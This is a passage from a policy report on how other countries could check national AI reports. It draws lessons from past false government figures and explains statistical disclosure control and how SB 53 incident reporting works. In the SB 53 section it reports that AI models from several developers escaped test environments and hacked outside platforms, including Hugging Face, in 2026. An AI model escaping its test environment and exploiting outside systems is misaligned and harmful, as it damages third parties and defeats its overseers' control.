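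A summary of unchecked reports can repeat their omissions. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, but it cannot review incidents that nobody reported. The OECD has already drawn lessons from the first 20 Hiroshima submissions, though its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page calls these lessons "preliminary".

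Compiling reports also weakens the legal checks. A company can make an honest mistake and the ministry can repeat it in good faith, so other countries can receive a false claim without anyone having lied. If the company did lie, a foreign government could not sue under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can. Officials may also be reluctant to prove that their own country's report was wrong. The recipients that SB 53 names for employees' warnings do not include an international review team. Speaking to foreign experts could be a crime for someone working on a secret military model.

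Companies and governments can each remove information from a report. A company might redact a compute figure to protect a trade secret, and the government might then cut the location of the data centre for security reasons. Other governments would see the gaps but might not know who made them. Some information would never be reported at all, since SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

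The government ministry could compare the companies' answers with the kinds of outside records a review team would want, such as cloud providers' customer lists, before passing them along. Other countries would still have to trust the ministry, which has its own reasons to want a report that shows no problems, but the ministry would at least have checked the companies' answers.

If the ministry has made no such comparison, its wording should make that clear. It should write "Developers told the ministry that they began four training runs" rather than "Developers began four training runs", because it has not checked the stronger claim. Bogen and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations identify any parts of their Hiroshima reports that independent auditors have examined, and state who did the work, when, and what they found. If a national report had the same labels, a review team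 could begin with the entries that nobody outside the company had checked.

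## How false national reports have been found out

Governments have long filed reports that no outsider had checked. They have reported on whales, plutonium, fish, budgets and greenhouse gases, and some of their figures were wrong by a factor of two or more. The way each error was found suggests what evidence reviewers of a national AI report might need.

The reports were false for different reasons. Some officials lied, some ran statistical offices too weak to produce a correct figure, and some disagreed with their critics about how to count. It is usually much easier to prove that a number is wrong than to prove that an official lied.

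### Soviet whaling

Under a 1946 convention, each whaling country had to send a central bureau the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales it caught. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) used these figures to set catch limits. The Soviet Union falsified its figures from 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. The fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks in the Antarctic but reported 2,710. They also killed 3,368 southern right whales, a protected species, and reported four.

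Some of the false figures were too high. The Soviet fleets reported about 8,000 more Antarctic fin whales than they killed, perhaps because they had to report enough legal catches to account for their products. In the North Pacific they reported female sperm whales as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males, and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take more of the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

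Soviet whaling crews broke the rules to meet the state plan. Crews that met their production target earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often set the next year's target at whatever the crews had just achieved. Soviet inspectors on one fleet recorded in 1966 that 4,391 of its 6,006 whales had been caught against the rules and that the fleet had still missed its target. The government therefore had accurate records all along, but revealing them was a crime.

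Other countries had reason to suspect the Soviet whaling reports. Scientists had fired numbered tags into humpbacks, and Soviet fleets returned two of the tags, saying they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. Other countries were catching fewer and fewer whales for the same effort, while the Soviet figures rose and fell erratically. A scientific committee responded by leaving most of the Soviet data out of its analysis. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) let countries report their own violations but had no procedure for reporting anyone else's. Norwegian critics kept their accusations out of its meetings because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave the IWC.

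Norway proposed international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but Soviet and Japanese resistance helped to delay them until 1972. Japanese observers then sailed on Soviet ships, and Soviet observers on Japanese ones, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Some observers colluded, and *What's the catch?* points out that one inspector could not be on deck 24 hours a day. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews had to distract the inspector for only about half an hour while they cut up an illegal whale. Soviet crews killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year.

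The fraud came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov announced it in a speech to 1,500 scientists, and he published an account in 1994. The introduction to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, calls the speech a national confession. Other biologists had preserved secret records from the period. According to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016), these records made it possible to correct most of the false data.

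Soviet officials told crew members who asked about the false reports that other countries were cheating too, which was partly true. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) used the recovered Soviet records to test Japan's reports on sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere. Before observers arrived, one Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which only 153 had reached the legal length of 11.6 metres. Japan killed 5,799 in the same period and reported that 5,686 were long enough. Japanese whalers could hardly have found 37 times as many legal females as the Soviet fleet.

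### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave its first list of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, North Korea showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated no more. It said it had extracted this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

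Inspectors could test that story chemically. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel, separates the plutonium and leaves radioactive waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. The inspectors took samples of both and found problems by July. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium did not match the waste or the stated history of the fuel. The agency's analyses pointed to several operations instead of one.

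This showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The agency's best hope of finding out was the waste. The IAEA noted that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

American satellite images showed two structures of the type used for storing such waste. North Korea had left both off its list and had planted trees to disguise them. Agency officials briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground level. When the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which can go beyond the places a country has declared. In March North Korea announced that it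 was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence. It also said that letting inspectors in would "legitimize the espionage acts" of an enemy that would then demand to see one base after another. Its atomic energy minister added that ordinary inspections could have cleared up the inconsistencies.

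The complaint about espionage deserves some weight, since the United States was a hostile power with its own aims. But the agency's main evidence came from samples of material that North Korea itself had presented, and the agency had offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as it could still take samples.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) records that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration. North Korea never admitted to a motive, but it probably wanted to keep material for a bomb, since it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

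### Greek deficits

EU countries report their budget deficits to Brussels twice a year and are supposed to keep them to 3% of GDP or less. In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7% for the previous year. By September the figure for that same year had been revised to 4.6%. A newly elected government had started an audit of the public finances, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had been asking questions for years.

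Eurostat (2004) then revised Greece's deficit figures back to 1997. It raised the 1997 deficit from 4.0% to 6.6% and the 1999 deficit from 1.8% to 3.4%. According to BBC News' *Greece warned on false euro data*, the corrections for 1997 to 2003 averaged 2.1 percentage points, and the true deficit was above the limit in every year. Greece had joined the euro in 2001 based on the original 1999 figure.

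Part of the gap came from a dispute over method. Eurostat wanted to count weapons when suppliers delivered them, but the Greek authorities said they had no delivery data, so the revised figures counted weapons when the government paid. Costas Simitis, prime minister until 2004, objected that his successors had inflated the earlier deficits by counting this way. The military correction added 0.86 percentage points to the 1999 deficit. Without it, the deficit would have been about 2.6%, and Greece would have met the limit that year.

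The second episode involved clearer deceit. In April 2009 Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0%, and Eurostat accepted it. On 21 October, after another change of government, Greece reported 7.7%. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) examined the differences. For example, Greece's public debt division had correctly calculated a €495 million adjustment for interest, but the accounting office reported it as €45 million. The Commission called this deliberate misreporting. It was more forgiving about money paid into state companies, which officials had probably misclassified because they did not know whether the companies were profitable.

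Even the October correction was questionable. The head of the statistical service contacted Eurostat repeatedly that month to complain of political interference. The finance ministry had told the service to record €2.5 billion of hospital debts in 2008, without evidence that they belonged to that year. These debts made up about half of the final increase in the deficit. The old government had gained from understating its deficit, but a new government may gain from exaggerating the one it inherits.

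Eurostat had watched Greece more closely than any other country, with ten visits and five public warnings about its data since 2004. But it had no power to audit, and EU rules relied on governments to report in good faith. When it asked about hospital debts in April 2009, it received official documents certifying the reported amounts, although a survey of hospitals had found about €1 billion more. Eurostat did catch some errors by comparing accounts. For example, the state-owned company DEKA had recorded transfers from the government as income, but the government had left them out of its own balance.

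The European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011) describes a rule change in July 2010 that gave Eurostat new audit powers. In November 2010, Eurostat published a Greek deficit of 15.4% for 2009, which the government had forecast a year earlier at 12.5%. Eurostat used its new powers to produce the figure, which was the first for Greece in at least five years to carry no reservations, according to Agence Europe's *First "reliable" Greek statistics in five years* (2010). A Greek court later convicted Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's new statistical office, of breach of duty for sending the figure to Eurostat without a vote of the office's board.

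### A gas in the air and fish in the sea

In two cases, scientists challenged national figures without access to the countries' records. One group measured the reported quantity directly, and the other had to predict it.

Factories that make HCFC-22, a chemical used in refrigeration and plastics, also produce a powerful greenhouse gas called HFC-23. They can destroy it instead of releasing it. China and India, which made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began ambitious programmes to reduce HFC-23 emissions in 2015. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017. But air measurements showed that emissions had risen.

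HFC-23 is well suited to this kind of check because it lasts for more than two centuries in the atmosphere. A year's emissions roughly equal the increase in the amount in the air plus the small amount that broke down. Monitoring stations can measure that increase without knowing which factories released the gas.

The gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions has narrowed but not closed. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* puts global emissions at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and 14,000 tonnes in 2023. The 2023 figure is still five times what countries had reported for 2021. Measured emissions from eastern China were also well above reported emissions, and sources other than HCFC-22 factories seem to explain only a small part of the difference.

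None of this proves that anyone lied, though a factory would have a plausible motive, since it saves money by not destroying the gas. Stanley and colleagues thought that factories might not have achieved the reductions they reported, or that there might be HCFC-22 production that nobody had reported. The reports could therefore be inaccurate or incomplete, and measurements of the world's air cannot show which.

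The dispute over China's fish catches is harder to judge. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the world's fishery statistics, and Watson and Pauly (2001) complained in *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends* that it mostly has to accept what governments send. They divided the oceans into about 176,000 cells and worked out how the catch in each depended on factors such as depth, surface temperature and plant growth. Their equation worked for most of the world but predicted far smaller catches near China than China had reported. For 1999 it implied a catch barely half the official one, according to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*. The excess was large enough to hide a decline in the world's total catch.

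The proposed motive resembles the Soviet one. Pang, Pauly and Watson traced the over-reporting to its political background, and in Down To Earth's *Fishy depictions*, Pauly linked it to leaders' production targets. On this account, local officials had reason to report growth whether or not production had grown.

But Watson and Pauly had estimated what China's waters should yield, and those waters might be unusual. In 2017 Cody Szuwalski and colleagues showed that an ecosystem model could roughly reproduce the reported catches in the East China Sea. In their model, heavy fishing had removed the large predators, so the smaller fish they ate became more abundant. China lowered its reported 2006 catch by more than 2 million tonnes after a national census. The revision supports the charge of over-reporting, but suggests a smaller error than Watson and Pauly had estimated for 1999.

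Pauly later accused China of the opposite error, under-reporting its catch, in distant waters. In *China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century*, Pauly, Belhabib and colleagues combined sightings of Chinese vessels around the world with the typical catch of each type of vessel. They estimated a catch more than ten times what China had reported to the FAO. A reviewer who expected inflated figures because of the coastal dispute would have looked for the wrong error.

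### Rankings altered by the World Bank

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The edition published in October 2017 ranked China 78th, up from 85th in the draft. In this case, the Bank itself made the change.

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate in January 2021, according to passages of the firm's report reproduced in Backer (2021). Staff first looked for ways to raise China's position, such as including data from Hong Kong. When that failed, the investigators alleged, the Bank's then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, "became directly involved". *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* (Niepelt) lists the three indicators that changed: starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China,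 for more capital. The investigation also found irregularities affecting Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan (NorvanReports, *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*).

Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The Fund's board reviewed the allegations and kept her in the job.

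Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, had said earlier that he had no confidence in changes of method that raised Chile's ranking under conservative governments and lowered it under socialist ones. The Bank denied any manipulation, and Romer resigned soon afterwards, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*. The later case came to light because a person the Bank describes only as an internal source raised it in June 2020. The Bank paused the rankings, published the investigation in September 2021 and dropped the *Doing Business* report.

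### What exposed them

The table sorts the evidence in each case by type, including evidence that people ignored at the time.

| Case | Physical traces | Cross-checks with other data | Insiders | New powers or outside audits | Time from false figure to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | Whale tags and collapsing stocks, which the IWC did not pursue | Catch rates unlike other countries' | Biologists kept secret records, and Yablokov went public | Observers from 1972 did not expose it | About 46 years |
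| North Korea's plutonium | Samples of plutonium and waste | Satellite images | None known | First inspections under a new agreement | About 2 months |
| China's fish catches | None | A model based on catches worldwide | None known | A later Chinese census | Still in dispute |
| Greek deficits | None | Two records of the same payments | The head of statistics complained in 2009 | A new government's audit in 2004, and Eurostat's powers in 2010 | More than 6 years for the oldest figures |
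| HFC-23 | Gas in the atmosphere | Measured emissions against expected ones | None known | None | About 5 years |
| *Doing Business* | None | None | An internal complaint | A law firm's investigation | Under 3 years |

These cases are a biased sample because the table can include only frauds that were discovered. If the Soviet Union had survived, scientists might still be using its whaling figures. Falsehoods are also less likely to appear in the table if they are small, leave no trace, or are known only to a few loyal people. So the table shows that each type of evidence has exposed a false report at least once, but not how often it does so. If reviewers exposed three false reports, there may have been only those three, or there may have been thirty.

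### When outsiders tested AI developers' figures

AI developers have already published figures that outside tests contradicted. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test built by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better test setup or a different set of problems, and did not accuse it of lying. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December, said that the released model was different from the one it had tested. The 25% may well have been accurate for the model and setup that OpenAI tested, but customers could not buy that combination.

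The same month, Meta advertised a score for its Llama 4 Maverick model that put it second on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and mentioned this only in small print. LMArena then tested the version the public could download, which came 32nd. Meta said it often experimented with custom versions, and denied having trained its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

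Both corrections came within weeks because anyone could test the released models. If a government reported on a model that a company uses only internally, outsiders could not check the report this way. A government reporting on dangerous abilities might also prefer a low score, whereas these companies wanted their models to look capable.

### What carries over to AI

Physical residue is the kind of evidence that would be least useful for checking AI reports. HFC-23 stays in the air for centuries and plutonium production leaves tonnes of waste, so inspectors can look for either years later. A training run uses a lot of electricity, but afterwards the chips are used for other work and the trained model is a file that a developer can copy, hide or delete. Reviewers who arrived a year later would rely mostly on records.

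Comparing two records of the same event should work about as well for AI reports as it did for Greek budgets. A shipment of chips appears in the manufacturer's sales records, the customs declaration and the data centre's inventory, and a ministry that wanted to hide it would have to alter all three, perhaps in several countries.

Reviewers could also compare countries, as Clapham and Ivashchenko did with whales. Suppose that verified records from one country show its AI chips busy 60% of the time, and a neighbour with the same chips reports 15%. The gap would be a good reason to ask for the neighbour's job logs, but it would not prove that the neighbour was hiding training runs, since it might have bought chips faster than it could use them. The argument over China's reported fish catches shows the danger of treating such a comparison as proof, and the danger is greater with AI because its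 methods change much faster than conditions at sea.

Reviewers of AI reports could also look for suspicious patterns around a legal limit. Japan reported that 88.5% of the female sperm whales it caught were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long, just above the minimum. A list of training runs that were all slightly below 10²⁶ FLOP would look similar. This might be innocent, because a developer can choose to stop a run below a threshold, unlike a whaler, who cannot choose how long a whale is. Reviewers would need to check whether the runs really ended there.

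Insiders are as valuable for checking AI reports as they were for whaling reports, but they may come forward very late. World Bank staff could complain internally and get an investigation. An engineer on a secret military model is more like the Soviet biologists, who had to wait for their government to fall before they could speak out. The biologists also had documents, and nobody could have corrected the catches species by species without those documents. California's five-year minimum for keeping unredacted documents would be too short in such a case, because the Soviet records took more than forty years to come out.

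Inspectors in North Korea used sampling to find the false statement within months, but they could not say how much plutonium was missing because they were refused access to two buildings. A government could allow reviewers into its commercial data centres but refuse access to another by declaring it military. If AI leaves few traces outside the building, that refusal would damage the review even more than North Korea's did. Other countries would at least know where the uncertainty was, provided that the reviewers were free to report the refusal.

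A review system also needs a procedure for raising doubts. IWC members suspected the Soviet Union for decades but had no procedure for accusing it, and Eurostat gained its audit powers only after Greece had misreported twice. A pledge-and-review agreement on AI would be prone to the same problem, because states join voluntarily and can threaten to leave. A routine way of asking questions would be easier to agree on before any state was under suspicion than during a dispute.

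Finally, the reviewers' work needs protection from the people they report to. An AI review body would depend on money and cooperation from the powerful states it assessed, much as the World Bank depended on China. Its teams could file a cryptographic commitment to their draft findings before any senior official saw them. Officials could still press for changes, but the teams could later prove what the draft had said.

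## Publishing only totals

A ministry that cannot publish each company's figures can publish their sum. Statistical offices do this with sales, production and wages, and in many countries the law requires them to keep businesses' survey answers confidential. A total can still reveal a company's figures, so the offices have rules for when to withhold one.

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a region that has a single mining company, so the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. If there are two companies, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to learn the other's. Statistical offices therefore usually don't publish a total with fewer than three contributors. They either leave the entry blank, which statisticians call suppression, or merge it with another, for example by combining two regions.

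Three contributors may not be enough if one is much bigger than the rest. Hundepool and colleagues imagine a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The region's total turnover is then a very good estimate of that company's turnover.

### The p-percent rule

The p-percent rule tests for this problem. A total is safe if what remains after subtracting the two largest contributions is at least p percent of the largest. If X is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions, the condition is:

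X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The statistical office chooses p. The rule is based on the second-largest contributor because that company can estimate a rival's figures more closely than any other company that knows only its own.

Suppose three developers use 60, 30 and 10 units of compute, and the ministry publishes the total of 100. The second developer subtracts its own 30 and learns that the largest used at most 70, which is 10 units, or about 17%, above the true figure. The total therefore passes at p = 10, which requires a remainder of at least 6, but fails at p = 20, which requires 12. The smallest developer learns only that the largest used at most 90. Without the third developer, the remainder would be zero and the total would fail for any p.

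A cruder rule blocks publication only if the largest company contributes more than a set share of the total, such as 90%. Hundepool and colleagues show that this is inadequate, using an example in which the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The total passes, but the second company can estimate the first's figure to within 2% by subtracting its own figure from the total.

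Even the p-percent rule can be too lenient if companies know a lot about each other, as AI developers often do. Suppose the second developer can estimate the smallest developer's 10 units to within 50%, perhaps from the smaller company's chip purchases. It can then estimate the largest developer's compute to within 5 units, or about 8%, so a total that passed at p = 10 is no longer safe. A cloud provider that hosts the two smaller developers would know their figures and could work out the largest one's exactly. The second developer could do the same if the smallest published its own figure.

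A company can also agree to let the office publish a total that would expose it. If the largest of the three developers consented, the office would only need to protect the other two. The total would then pass at p = 20, because the remaining 10 units are more than 20% of 30, which is 6. The ministry would still have to consider whether the total was a security secret.

Statistical offices can publish the rule, but they keep the value of p secret. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of guidance from a US federal committee on statistics, gives an example in which p is 20. A reader uses the published row and column totals to work out that a missing figure lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the office left a margin of exactly 20% either way, they can work out that the figure is 100.

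Keeping p secret would be awkward in a national AI report, because a ministry could raise it to justify withholding an embarrassing total. The ministry could disclose p to the review team in confidence, and the team could check that the ministry had set it before collecting the figures.

A total that lets readers work out a company's figure can also make the next report less accurate. Hundepool and colleagues warn that a company whose figure becomes known may refuse to answer the next survey, or answer inaccurately if the law requires a reply.

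### Subtracting one total from another

Two totals that each pass the test can together reveal a company's figure. Suppose a fourth developer starts work and uses 8 units. The ministry publishes a national total of 108. To show how much established companies have grown, it also publishes a total of 100 for the three developers that reported the year before. Both totals pass at p = 10, but anyone can subtract one from the other and learn that the fourth developer used 8 units.

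Hundepool and colleagues give an example from industrial statistics. An office withholds the production figure for one branch of an industry but publishes the industry total, €56,600 million, and the figures for the other two branches, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Subtracting these two from the total shows that the withheld figure is €998 million. To protect it, the office must also withhold either another branch's figure, even though that figure is harmless by itself, or the industry total.

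Staff can choose the extra gaps in a small table by hand, but larger tables need software. For AI, the harder task would be keeping track of what others publish. An energy regulator might release the electricity use of data centres by region, or a neighbouring country might publish a total that includes a company with offices in both countries. A ministry that checked only its own tables could fail to notice that readers can work out a company's figure by subtracting one published total from another.

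### Too few companies to hide among

Statistical offices can usually merge a small group of companies into a larger one. But most countries have no developer training models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a country that has one or two cannot publish a safe total for them. Even a country with ten developers could have trouble. If the largest used 90 units and the other nine used one each, subtracting the two largest amounts from the total would leave 8, which is less than 10% of 90. Splitting the total between training and other uses, or between released and internal models, would leave fewer companies in each part.

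The ministry could publish a wide range, such as "between 50 and 200 units". The second developer in the earlier example could then work out only that its rivals together used between 20 and 170 units. But the national total could triple from 60 to 180 without leaving the range, so readers might miss the kind of growth that worried them.

A two-year delay would make a compute figure less useful to rivals, but other countries would also learn of a broken pledge two years late.

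Several countries could publish one combined total. This would help hide how much computing each country has, which a national total reveals to rival states even when it protects every company. But each government could subtract its own figure from the combined total. If only two countries took part, each would learn the other's figure, so the pool would need at least three and would have to pass the p-percent rule for countries as well as companies. The combined total also couldn't be used to check whether any one country had kept its promises.

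Some statistical offices add random errors to their data to protect companies. If a ministry did this in a national AI report, the review team would have to determine whether an incorrect figure came from the ministry's method or from a company's false statement.

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

All these methods assume that someone, usually the ministry, collects every company's figure and adds them up. But companies might not trust a ministry with their figures, and governments pooling theirs might not trust any common office. A cryptographic method called secure multiparty computation lets them compute the total without showing their figures to anyone.

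In a simple version, each developer splits its figure into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two developers. The last three digits of the parts' sum give the figure. For example, the largest developer, A, splits 60 into 412, 873 and 775, which add up to 2,060.

| Developer's figure | Part that A holds | Part that B holds | Part that C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
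| A: 60 | 412 | 873 | 775 |
| B: 30 | 150 | 644 | 236 |
| C: 10 | 905 | 318 | 787 |
| Sum, last three digits | 467 | 835 | 798 |

Each developer adds the parts it holds and announces the last three digits of the sum. The three announced numbers add up to 2,100, and the last three digits of that give the total, 100. B has seen only one part of A's figure. That part is 873, which would be equally likely whatever A's figure was. More complex versions can first test the total against the p-percent rule and reveal it only if it passes.

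The cryptography hides the inputs during the calculation, but it does not change what people can work out from the answer, so B can still subtract 30 from 100. The cryptography also cannot stop A from entering 20 instead of 60, and the lie would be harder to notice because nobody sees the number. To prevent this, reviewers could first check A's figure against its job logs, and A could file a cryptographic commitment to the figure they checked. The calculation would then accept A's number only with a mathematical proof that it matched the commitment.

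### Merged categories in greenhouse gas inventories

Climate reporting already combines some figures to protect companies. Countries in the Paris Agreement may designate data as confidential, and the agreement's reporting rules accept a minimum level of aggregation to protect business and military information. A country's inventory lists emissions by gas and source in common tables. Where the country has no number to give, it enters a code called a notation key, as UNFCCC's *Preparing for implementation of the enhanced transparency framework under the Paris Agreement* (2023) notes. "C" means confidential, and "IE" means the country has included the emissions elsewhere.

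Suppose a country has one factory making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, and several making nitric acid. Both processes release nitrous oxide. If the country published the adipic acid emissions separately, a competitor could divide them by a typical emission rate and estimate the factory's output. The country can instead publish one total for both acids and enter "IE" (included elsewhere) on the adipic acid line.

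The national total stays correct, which matters most when a country has pledged to cut its total emissions. But an outsider can no longer check whether the adipic acid factory's emissions are plausible for its size. Countries can also report some fluorinated gases in the tables as an unspecified mix. If a country included its HFC-23 in that mix, scientists who measured the gas in the air would have no reported national figure to compare with their own.

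Merging figures into a total would hide more in an AI report than in an emissions report. A tonne of nitrous oxide has the same effect on the climate whichever factory released it, but the size of each training run matters. One run of 10²⁷ FLOP and a hundred runs of 10²⁵ FLOP add up to the same total, yet if nobody told the ministry about any of them, only the first would break a pledge to notify it of every run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

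### California's first incident report

California's AI law SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to send the governor and the Legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

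The law, as published on the legal database CounselStack, requires the office to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It must also omit anything that other laws forbid it to disclose. The developers' original incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot use them to learn what the office left out.

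SB 53 requires developers to describe what they redact from the documents they publish, but does not require the office to describe what it omits from its report. If the report mentions no theft of model weights, a reader may not know whether none occurred or the office left one out. The office could reduce this uncertainty by stating how many incidents it omitted. Removing a company's name may also do little to protect the company. Readers who followed the news in 2026 would recognise the unnamed developer whose models escaped from a test and hacked a platform that hosts AI models.

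The total could also be low for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The office must review incident reports from developers, but it can leave reports from the public unreviewed, and those are not counted. The law also lets the office accept compliance with a suitable federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. A developer that chose this option could obey the law without its incidents being counted in the state's total.

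The definition of an incident probably excludes far more. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and none of these events triggered the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

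In November the California governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. That month the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The first yearly report could therefore follow the law's definition and still leave out an incident that led the state to sue.

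OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or testing. Its proposal would require developers to monitor those models for conduct such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The governor's office has also recommended more incident reporting. If the Legislature agrees, the yearly count could jump even if developers have no more accidents than before. The office that publishes the count could avoid confusion by giving it under both the old and new definitions for a few years.

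### What a total can show

Totals are good for following trends, as long as the definitions stay the same. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect serious AI incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and a yearly count could help test that prediction. A rate would be more useful than a count. If incidents rose from 4 to 6 while the number of frontier models in use rose from 20 to 60, the rate would have fallen by half. The reported rate might also rise only because developers had started looking harder for incidents, so the report should describe how they monitor their models.

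A total can show whether a government kept a pledge about the total itself, such as a national limit on training compute, but usually not whether each developer kept its own pledge. Suppose three developers each promise to use no more than 50 units of compute. Their total could be 100, well below the combined limit of 150, even though one of them used 60. A total above 150 would prove that at least one developer had broken the promise, but not which one. Only a total of 50 or less would prove that all three had kept it.

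These conclusions depend on the accuracy of the figures that went into the total. If the largest developer reports 40 units instead of 60, the national total falls from 100 to 80, which doesn't look suspicious. If each developer's figure is typically wrong by 10%, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel out and the total of 100 is typically wrong by about 7 units. Lies and shared biases do not cancel out. If all three developers understate their compute by 20% because they leave out failed experiments, the total is also 20% too low. Such errors can also hide a trend, as critics said China's inflated fish catch figures had done.

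Publishing only a total also prevents some of the best-informed readers from spotting mistakes. An engineer who read a list of training runs might notice that one was missing, and a rival might know that a company's figure was too small for the number of chips it had bought. Neither could learn much from a total of 100. Someone therefore needs to check the companies' figures before the ministry adds them up, and the ministry should state how much of the published total was checked.

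The ministry's statement about what reviewers checked could also reveal a developer's figure. If the ministry wrote that reviewers had checked two developers' figures, covering 90 of the 100 units, anyone could work out that the third developer used 10. If it wrote "more than three-quarters" instead, other governments would know nearly as much about how far to trust the total, without learning the third developer's figure.

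## How the Paris Agreement reviews a report with confidential data

Under Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, countries report on their emissions and pledges every two years, and experts from other countries review each report. If a country has merged one factory's emissions into a larger total, the reviewers can ask to see the factory's figure. Their published report can then comment on the total without revealing that figure. This confidential review works in practice, although governments designed it to be gentle on the countries under review.

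The detailed rules are in decision 18/CMA.1, which governments adopted in December 2018. Under the text published by the UNFCCC, reviews should proceed in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner" that respects national sovereignty and avoids placing an undue burden on countries.

### One review, from filing to publication

A country's report must contain an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its pledge. Developed countries must also report the money and technology they provide to poorer ones. Each country uploads its report to an online portal, and the secretariat, the climate convention's permanent staff, posts it on the web. Reviewers therefore start with a public document and see confidential material only later, if at all.

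The secretariat chooses the review team from a roster of experts nominated by governments and intergovernmental organisations. Each expert must first complete a training programme. The team must include an expert on every major source of emissions and two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The same team cannot review a country twice in a row.

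A review can take one of four forms:

- In an in-country review, the team visits the country, with its consent.
- In a centralised review, the team meets in one place and may cover several countries.
- In a desk review, the members work from their own countries.
- In a simplified review, the secretariat checks an emissions inventory for completeness and consistency without a team. This happens in years when no full report is due.

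Reviewers must visit a country to review its first report and the report that covers whether it achieved its pledge. But a developing country can choose a centralised review instead if it decides that it needs the flexibility, and the reviewers may not question that decision.

The full reviews follow a timetable built around a single review week.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 14 weeks before the review week | The secretariat and the country agree on the date |
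| At least 10 weeks before | The secretariat picks the team |
| At least 4 weeks before | The team sends its first questions, which the country should answer within 2 weeks |
| End of the review week | The team gives the country its draft findings |
| Within 2 months after the week | The team sends the country a draft report |
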